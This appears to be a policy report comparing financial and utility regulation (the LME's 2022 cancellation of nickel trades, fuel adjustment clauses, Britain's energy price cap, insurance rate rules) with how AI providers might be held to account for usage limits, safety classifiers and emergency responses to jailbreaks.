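| 04:49 | With nickel at about $60,000, staff suspend the price bands |
| 05:50 | Chamberlain concludes that the market is disorderly |
| 06:08 | Nickel peaks at $101,365 |
| 07:24 | LME Clear estimates that traders would owe another $19.75 billion in margin |
| 08:15 | The LME stops nickel trading and warns that it may reverse the morning's trades |
| 09:00 | Executives meet for 52 minutes to decide what to do about the trades |
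| 12:05 | The LME cancels every nickel trade made since midnight |

The price bands could catch typing errors but could not stop a panic. The system rejected a trade outside the bands, but the trade could still go through if the trader confirmed that the price was intentional.

The executives expected at least five member firms to default if the trades stood. LME Clear would then have had to buy nickel to cover the firms' positions, which would have raised the price and caused more defaults. The executives considered keeping the trades and calculating margin from the previous day's price, but LME Clear's chief executive thought this would leave LME Clear with too little money to cover a default. They also rejected changing the prices of the trades, because the traders might never have agreed to the new ones.

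Later investigation suggested that the cause was a short squeeze. Several firms had bet on a lower price and had to buy nickel to limit their losses, and other traders pushed the price up because they knew about this. Chamberlain did not know the cause when he made his decisions.

The hedge fund Elliott said the London Metal Exchange's cancellation of nickel trades cost it $456 million in profit, and the trading firm Jane Street put its loss at $15 million. Both sued and lost in the High Court, and Elliott appealed. *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) quotes Jane Street as saying that traders should be able to rely on trades made in good faith.

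### How the courts reviewed the decision

The LME's rules let it cancel a trade whenever it considers this appropriate. Both sides accepted that the European law behind the rule limits the power to exceptional cases. Elliott argued that the LME also needed a published policy on when it would cancel trades. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and thought that defining exceptional circumstances in advance might even be undesirable.

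The court deferred to the LME on whether the market was disorderly and how far to investigate, because the LME was an expert body acting under great pressure. It would have intervened only if no reasonable exchange could have thought it knew enough to decide. But the court judged for itself whether the procedure was fair, and it criticised the High Court for giving the LME wide discretion there. It also held that traders had not agreed to weaker review by accepting the LME's rules.

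Elliott complained that the LME had not given it a chance to object, although other traders had telephoned Chamberlain that morning. The court found the procedure fair because the 08:15 notice had warned everyone, traders then had almost four hours to respond, and a meeting open to all of them might have delayed the decision until the next day. Elliott also could not name anything it would have said that might have changed the result.

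Even a successful challenge might not have led to damages, because British law protects the LME from paying them for its regulatory decisions unless it acts in bad faith or violates human rights. The court found no human rights violation, because Elliott's trades had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel them. The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in January 2025, according to the LME's summary of the litigation.

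Two months later, the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the LME, fined it £9.2 million for inadequate systems and controls. The authority found that the relatively junior staff on duty in the early hours lacked enough training to recognise a disorderly market, and that the price rose faster after they suspended the price bands. The fine is consistent with the judgments because the authority examined the LME's preparation for a disorderly market, not whether Chamberlain could lawfully cancel the trades, which was the question before the courts.

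Like the LME, an AI provider that withdraws a model overnight may have to act before it understands the cause of the problem. It also has money at stake, as the LME's sister company did. But the courts could apply public-law standards of fairness to the LME only because it acts as a public regulator. AI providers do not, so in England a customer would usually have to rely on the contract and its weaker test of rationality.

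### The devices compared

| Device | Trigger | Permitted size | Clock | Reviewer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel clause | Fuel costs change | The change in cost | Reviews at least every two and four years | FERC | New clause, or refund of imprudent costs |
| Formula rate | New cost figures | Whatever the formula gives | Yearly update | Customers, then FERC | Correction and refund |
| Price cap | New inflation figure | Inflation minus X, on average | Yearly, with a reset after several years | Industry regulator | Order to comply, or a new X |
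| File and use | Insurer files a rate | No fixed limit | Filing before use | State regulator | Later rejection |
| Use and file | Insurer starts charging a rate | No fixed limit | Filing within a set number of days | State regulator | Later rejection |
| New York flex rating for cars | Insurer changes its rates | 5% on average in 12 months | No wait for approval | State regulator | Prior approval for larger changes |
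| California prior approval | Insurer applies | No fixed limit, but a hearing on request above 7% or 15% | 60 days from notice, or 180 from receipt, with exceptions | Insurance commissioner | Rejection |
| Futures exchange's ordinary rule | Exchange certifies it | No fixed limit | 10 business days, plus 90 days if stayed | CFTC | Stay or objection |
| Futures exchange's emergency rule | Threat that needs immediate action | No fixed limit | Report within 24 hours | CFTC | Stay or objection |
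| Stock exchange fee | Exchange files it | No fixed limit | Immediate effect, then 60 days for suspension | SEC | Suspension, then approval or rejection |
| LME's power to cancel | Exceptional disorder | Any trade | None | Courts and Financial Conduct Authority | Court ruling, fine, and rarely damages |

### Bands for routine changes

Bands could work well for weekly limits and rate caps on ordinary plans. For example, a rule might let a provider cut a subscriber's allowance by up to 10% at any time but require 15 days' notice of a larger cut. Anthropic's cut to Claude Code's weekly limits in September 2026 would have complied with such a rule.

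The rule would have to measure cuts against a fixed reference, such as the allowance a year earlier. Otherwise a provider could cut the limit by 10% every month, for a total of 47% in half a year, without giving notice. The band should also apply to each subscriber's allowance rather than the average, because halving the allowance of one subscriber in ten lowers the average by only 5%.

To cover the changes that users notice immediately, a band would need to apply to every limit that can interrupt someone's work. A band on weekly limits alone would not have covered Anthropic's peak-hours reduction of March 2026, which affected only the five-hour allowance.

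If a promotion's temporary increase raised the reference, providers would offer fewer promotions. The calculation could therefore exclude a promotion with a fixed end date until the provider had extended it, say, twice. Claude Code's summer promotion would have lost its exemption under that rule.

Bands are a poor fit for safety classifiers. A 10% change in the score at which a classifier blocks a request could have almost no effect or let through many dangerous requests, depending on how the scores are distributed.

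### Formulas tied to test results

A formula for classifiers could instead depend on measured errors. A provider might be allowed to loosen a classifier as long as an independent tester was confident that it missed no more than a set share of harmful requests. If later tests showed a higher share, the provider would have to restore the old classifier, just as a fuel clause lowers prices when fuel costs fall as well as raising them when costs rise.

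The number of tests matters a great deal. Suppose a classifier catches all n harmful requests in a random sample. Its true miss rate p could still be above zero, and the highest value consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n

A perfect score on 300 requests therefore supports a limit of 1%, and a limit of 0.1% requires a perfect score on about 3,000. For biology, where one missed request could contribute to an epidemic, even 0.1% may be too high, and a tester might struggle to write enough realistic requests to support a lower limit.

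A utility usually cannot control the market price of fuel, and customers can look that price up. A provider, however, can train its classifier on requests like those in the test, so that its score improves more than its real performance. To prevent this, the tester would have to keep the requests secret and replace them regularly. A reviewer could also investigate afterwards how the provider got its score, much as regulators check whether a utility bought its fuel prudently.

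Another formula could tie usage limits to computing capacity. Under this formula, subscribers' limits would have risen automatically when Anthropic rented SpaceX's data centre in May 2026. But a provider decides how to divide its capacity among subscribers, business customers and the training of new models, so it could claim a shortage it had created. The formula would be reliable only if an auditor could see how the provider divided all its capacity.

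### Emergency changes

Emergency power is best suited to tightening safeguards after the provider discovers a problem such as a serious new jailbreak. The provider would act at once and report to a reviewer within 24 hours, giving its reasons and any objections from its own staff. The report could stay confidential for as long as its details might help attackers.

The definition of an emergency should be narrower than the CFTC's, since a provider could otherwise treat ordinary high demand as an emergency. It should cover a sudden data-centre failure but not predictable weekday demand, so Anthropic's peak-hours reduction would not have qualified. Each emergency restriction should also have an end date, which neither the CFTC's procedure nor the LME's rule requires. For example, the LME first stopped nickel trading for at least the rest of the day and reopened the market eight days later.

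The LME handled the crisis in two steps, an approach worth copying. It stopped trading first, then took almost four more hours to decide whether to cancel the trades. An AI provider could likewise first pause access, announce which further steps it was considering, and hear from customers before closing accounts or removing a model for longer.

A reviewer could also check in advance how a provider has prepared for emergencies. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. In light of the nickel crisis, a reviewer would want to know whether the person on duty at 5 a.m. can recognise a serious report and whom they must contact before restricting the model.

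## What studies of regulated industries found

Economists and auditors have studied for decades how slow approvals, automatic formulas and price caps affect electricity and insurance markets. Much of their work concerns what happens when a company's costs change faster than the price it may charge, and who pays the difference.

### When costs outrun approvals

Before 1973, a US electricity company whose fuel became more expensive usually had to recover the extra cost through a rate case. These cases often took a year or more, according to Energy News Network (2022). After the 1973 Arab oil embargo, regulators in most states let utilities pass some or all of their fuel costs directly to customers. *The Impact of a Fuel Adjustment Clause on the Regulated Firm's Value* (Clarke, 1978) notes that shareholders had absorbed the extra cost until then.

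Home insurance allows a more recent comparison, because some US states regulate the same companies much more strictly than others. In *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022) used insurers' filings to measure how tightly each state restricts rates. They found that after losses, insurers changed their rates less often and by smaller amounts in stricter states. The insurers made up for this by raising rates in states with looser rules, so homeowners there helped pay for storms elsewhere. In the long run, rates reflected the actual risk less closely, and more insurers left the strict states.

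A state with strict regulation may have other features that drive insurers away, since states do not choose their rules at random. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing places on either side of state borders, where the weather is much the same. Ge, discussing an early version of the paper, noted that government flood insurance absorbs a large share of climate losses and suggested examining insurers' profits to help show how much of the cost the companies bore themselves.

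An AI provider could shift a shortage in the same way. If a rule protected EU consumers' weekly limits, a provider short of computing capacity might instead cut limits for Americans, or for businesses the rule did not cover. A reviewer who looked only at the protected plans would conclude that the rule had worked.

### Britain's household energy price cap

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has capped default tariffs, which households pay if they have not chosen a fixed deal, since January 2019. The cap limits the price of each unit of energy and the daily standing charge, so a household that uses more still pays more.

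To set the price cap, Ofgem adds up what it should cost to supply a household, including wholesale energy, networks, government schemes, the supplier's running costs and a small profit. Ofgem's *Energy price cap (default tariff) update from 1 April 2026* (2026) explains that at each update the regulator puts new figures into formulas it has already settled. For households with cheaper electricity at night, Ofgem's *Energy price cap* puts the annual bill under the April 2026 cap at £1,108, of which £482 was wholesale energy, £25 profit and £11 an allowance for uncertain costs. If the formula had underestimated wholesale costs by 8%, the error would have used up both the profit and the allowance for uncertain costs.

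Until 2022, Ofgem updated its energy price cap twice a year, using six months of wholesale prices that ended two months before the new cap began. The cap for October 2021 to March 2022 therefore reflected prices only up to the end of July. But the wholesale price of gas rose nearly sixfold between February and December 2021, according to *The energy supplier market* (2022), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Suppliers had to wait until April 2022 to pass on increases from August onwards.

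Customers' behaviour added to the cost of the delay. The capped tariff had been one of the more expensive on the market, but over the summer it became the cheapest, so households that would normally have taken a new fixed deal stayed on it. Suppliers buy energy in advance for the customers they expect, so they had to buy more for these households at the current price and sell it at the capped one. Ofgem's *Price cap* (2022) estimates that this cost suppliers up to £900 million in six months.

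Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 energy suppliers with nearly four million household customers failed. No customers lost their supply, because Ofgem moved most of them to other companies and the government paid to keep the largest failed supplier, Bulb, running. The National Audit Office reported an estimate that the other failures cost £2.7 billion, or about £94 per customer, and called it very uncertain. Bulb had cost another £0.9 billion by then, with £1 billion more budgeted. Current News' *Ofgem confirms price cap to be set quarterly* gives a total of £4.6 billion, which matches the sum of these three amounts.

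The price cap was probably not the main cause of the supplier failures. The National Audit Office thought many of the suppliers would have failed even without it, because they had little cash and paid for daily operations with money customers had paid in advance. But it found that the cap raised the cost of each failure. A company that took over a failed supplier's customers had to buy energy for them at crisis prices, could charge them only the capped price, and recovered the difference through everyone's bills.

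Ofgem had also not tested the cap in depth against a long rise in prices, and a flaw in the formula went unnoticed while the market was calm. The formula used the price of energy for the next 12 months, although each cap lasted only six. Suppliers therefore lost money when energy for the coming winter cost more than energy for the following summer, but they usually made it back six months later. In Ofgem's model, winter losses and summer gains each came to £42 per customer over the cap's first three years. Suppliers then lost £37 per customer in the winter of 2021–22 alone, with little prospect of an equal gain.

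Ofgem redesigned the cap in August 2022. The new version follows the market more closely, but the prices used to set it are still months old by the time it expires.

| | Before October 2022 | Quarterly design |
|---|---|---|
| How long each cap lasts | Six months | Three months |
| Wholesale prices used | Six months | Three months |
| Gap before the cap starts | Two months | 30 working days |
| Age of the newest price when the cap ends | About 8 months | About 4½ months |

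Ofgem estimated that updating the price cap quarterly would reduce suppliers' risk from unexpected changes in demand by 74%. It also added an allowance for losses that the old formula had not covered. In a separate decision, it gave itself the power to change the cap between updates in exceptional circumstances.

The faster updates made customers' bills less stable. In October 2022 the cap rose to £3,549 a year for a typical household, so high that the government held typical bills to £2,500 and paid suppliers the difference. Credit Connect's *Ofgem announces quarterly price cap change* reports that the charity Age UK called the quarterly updates a "hammer blow" to people already struggling. Ofgem answered that customers also pay when suppliers fail, and that their bills would fall sooner once wholesale prices did.

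Another large price increase will test the new design this winter. Conflict in the Middle East has roughly tripled wholesale gas prices, and on 25 November 2026 Ofgem announced that the cap would rise by 26% on 1 January, to £2,166. In *Energy price cap to rise by 26% from January 2027*, Ofgem credits its own financial rules with putting suppliers on a much stronger footing.

News Anyway's *Energy price cap to rise 26 per cent to £2,166* (2026) reports that Ofgem's new definition of a typical household assumes about 7% less electricity use and 17% less gas use than the old one. Under the old definition, the same prices would give a bill of £2,451. An AI provider that described its limits in hours of typical use could similarly make an allowance look bigger by assuming lighter use.

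A guaranteed weekly allowance at a fixed price would expose an AI provider to much the same rush of customers that the cap caused. If computing power became scarce and other providers cut their limits, heavy users would move to the guaranteed plan, and its provider would have to serve them just when capacity was most expensive. A large company could absorb the loss for a while, but a small one that rents its computers by the month might not be able to, and its customers would then lose the service the guarantee was supposed to protect.

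### Fuel clauses and the incentive to buy cheaply

One advantage of delay is that a company keeps whatever it saves until its next rate case. A fuel clause removes the incentive to save on fuel.

The best-known evidence on fuel buying comes from US states that ended ordinary price regulation of power plants around 2000. Utilities there sold their plants or moved them into unregulated companies (divestiture), and the plants then competed to sell electricity and bore their own fuel costs. In *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (2014, final version 2015), Cicala used fuel records from 1990 to 2009 to compare each divested plant with plants within 200 miles that had burned the same type of coal and had not changed status. Divested plants paid 12% less for coal than they would have under regulation, saving about $1 billion a year, but the price they paid for gas did not change.

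Cicala attributes the difference to what regulators could see. Gas trades at public prices, so a regulator can easily tell if a utility has overpaid. Utilities buy coal under confidential contracts, and each plant needs coal with particular characteristics, which gives its managers an excuse for a high price.

The study does not isolate the effect of the fuel clause, because divestiture also brought competition and ended the regulator's oversight of costs. The result for gas suggests that passing on costs does little damage by itself when outsiders can check the price.

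Han, Houde and colleagues (2021), in a comment under the same title, challenged the 12% figure. They found that seven of the 87 divested plants in their analysis accounted for most of it. All seven belonged to Commonwealth Edison in Illinois and had once paid several times as much for coal as any other plant. About two-thirds of the fall in their coal price came before divestiture, largely because Commonwealth Edison had renegotiated a contract in 1992. When Han, Houde and colleagues used statistical methods that limit the influence of such outliers, the saving shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

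Cicala (2021) replied that these plants had been locked into expensive long-term contracts and got market prices only after deregulation. He also found that both coal and gas plants cut the prices they paid for fuel by about as much as they had originally overpaid compared with their neighbours. The two sides disagree about the cause of Commonwealth Edison's savings, but their other results are fairly consistent. The typical regulated plant seems to have bought its coal at close to a fair price, while a few overpaid heavily for years.

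Regulation can distort fuel buying in other ways too. *Dynamic Regulatory Distortions* (Jha, 2023) estimates that an implicit subsidy for storing coal cost $1.3 billion a year, or 14% of what plants spent on coal, mostly because plants bought coal at the wrong times. That subsidy is separate from the fuel clause, so this figure doesn't measure the clause's effect either.

Regulators have tried to restore utilities' incentive to control fuel costs by making them bear part of any increase. A utility with a 10% share would lose 60 cents per megawatt-hour if its fuel cost rose by $6 per megawatt-hour. Graniere, Duann and Hegazy (1993) examined incentives of this general kind and concluded that none had brought any utility to its maximum cost efficiency. An incentive could fall short of that demanding standard and still save customers money.

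Adjustment clauses also tend to expand to cover more costs. Energy News Network reports that some coal producers put extra services into their fuel contracts so that utilities could pass on these costs too. The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Rate adjustment clauses* proposes limiting such clauses to costs that are large, that change quickly and unexpectedly, and that the company cannot prudently manage. An AI provider's shortage of computing power could easily meet the first two conditions but would often fail the third, because the provider controls how it divides its capacity.

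The contrast between coal and gas suggests that an AI formula could work if a reviewer can check it. A reviewer could check a formula based on tokens, because users can count the tokens they receive. A formula based on the provider's internal costs would be harder to check, much like a confidential coal contract.

### Quality and investment under a controlled price

Regulators often combine price caps with service standards because a company that cannot raise its price has a reason to let its service get worse. For example, an electricity company could employ fewer repair crews, which would make power cuts longer but not more frequent. This prediction is based on the company's incentives, not on measured results.

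An AI provider could likewise keep a weekly limit the same but weaken the model behind it, for example by lowering the default effort setting. The help page would still list the same limit, so each user would have to work out the change from the model's answers. A rule that protected only the size of the allowance would encourage providers to do this.

The provider could also save money on safeguards, for example by running a smaller classifier that misses more harmful requests. Customers would be even less likely to object, because most would notice only that the service had become faster or blocked them less often. Electricity customers notice an outage, but somebody would have to test the classifier for missed requests to learn that its quality had fallen.

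Regulation based on costs can lead companies to invest too much. Regulated utilities earn a return on their equipment, which gives them a reason to buy more of it. Cicala found that regulated plants were more likely to meet pollution rules by installing scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke and cost around $400 per kilowatt of capacity, while divested plants more often switched to low-sulphur coal. If a reviewer judged an AI provider's safeguards by how much the provider spent on them, the provider might build expensive classifiers and write long reports instead of using cheaper measures that worked better.

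The evidence on the British cap's overall effect on prices is weaker than the cap's prominence suggests. Before the cap began, officials expected it to save customers on default tariffs about £1 billion a year. By June 2022, neither the government nor Ofgem had fully evaluated its costs and benefits. The National Audit Office credited it with making suppliers more efficient but thought it might have reduced competition, since suppliers had less room to offer different prices.

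### How well regulators review

Before 2019, Ofgem licensed energy suppliers without examining their finances in detail, and it did not formally refuse a single application. It wanted new companies to bring competition and accepted that some would fail. The number of household suppliers grew from 12 in 2010 to a peak of 70 in 2018.

Ofgem began to assess new applicants more closely in July 2019, but did not tighten the rules for existing suppliers until January 2021, months before gas prices rose sharply. Some people in the industry told the National Audit Office that Ofgem had reacted slowly to possible breaches and was asking for new powers without having fully used the ones it had.

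A higher refusal rate alone would not prove that a regulator reviews carefully. Companies learn what a regulator will accept and adjust their requests, so even a strict regulator may rarely need to refuse anything, and a lenient one may still trim inflated requests every time. The insurance research is also harder to interpret for this reason, because filings leave out the increases that insurers chose not to request. A better way to test an AI reviewer would be to give it some changes with known flaws and count how many it caught.

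Regulators may also favour particular companies, which economists call regulatory capture. Cicala tested for it by looking at plants that had burned coal from their own state, where mines and miners have the most political influence. After divestiture, these plants bought about 25% more of their coal from other states than comparable regulated plants. This suggests that regulators had let plants buy expensive local coal. The evidence is indirect because Cicala observed purchases, not lobbying. A utility may also have had its own reasons to stay on good terms with local employers.

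In this case the utilities' suppliers benefited, so a reviewer can be independent of the company it regulates and still favour someone else. Cloud companies that profit from heavier use could put pressure on an AI reviewer, as could large customers who want looser safeguards. The reviewer might also hear too little from people outside the market, who would bear most of the harm from a mistake and couldn't object by cancelling an account.

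### Prices compared with rare disasters

The findings about incentives probably apply to ordinary usage limits. A provider that cannot cut one limit has the same reason as an insurer to recover the cost elsewhere, and one with a fixed allowance has the same reason as a utility to save on quality. A reviewer can measure both effects with data providers already hold, such as tokens delivered, response times and the share of requests sent to a fallback model.

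Safeguards against severe harm are much harder to study this way. Han and colleagues could reasonably exclude seven unusual plants because they wanted to know what happened at a typical one. For a biology classifier, the reviewer's main concern is the one request in many millions that helps somebody start an epidemic. That request would not show up in an average, because the typical request is a harmless question about homework.

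Such events are also too rare for counting them to reveal much about the risk, whereas a regulator of electricity prices gets new evidence with every monthly bill. If a provider loosens a classifier and two years pass without a disaster, that record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of 1.5 disasters a year, assuming they happen independently and at a constant rate.

Cicala had 20 years of records, and the plants kept running throughout. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less than three months, so a study of one model's safeguards could be out of date before anyone finished it. Cicala also had nearby regulated plants for comparison. A provider that changes a classifier for everyone on the same day leaves no comparison group, but one that changes it for a random tenth of its users first would create one. A reviewer could then learn within weeks how many harmless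 requests the new classifier blocks, but would still have to rely mainly on simulated attacks to find out how many dangerous ones it misses.
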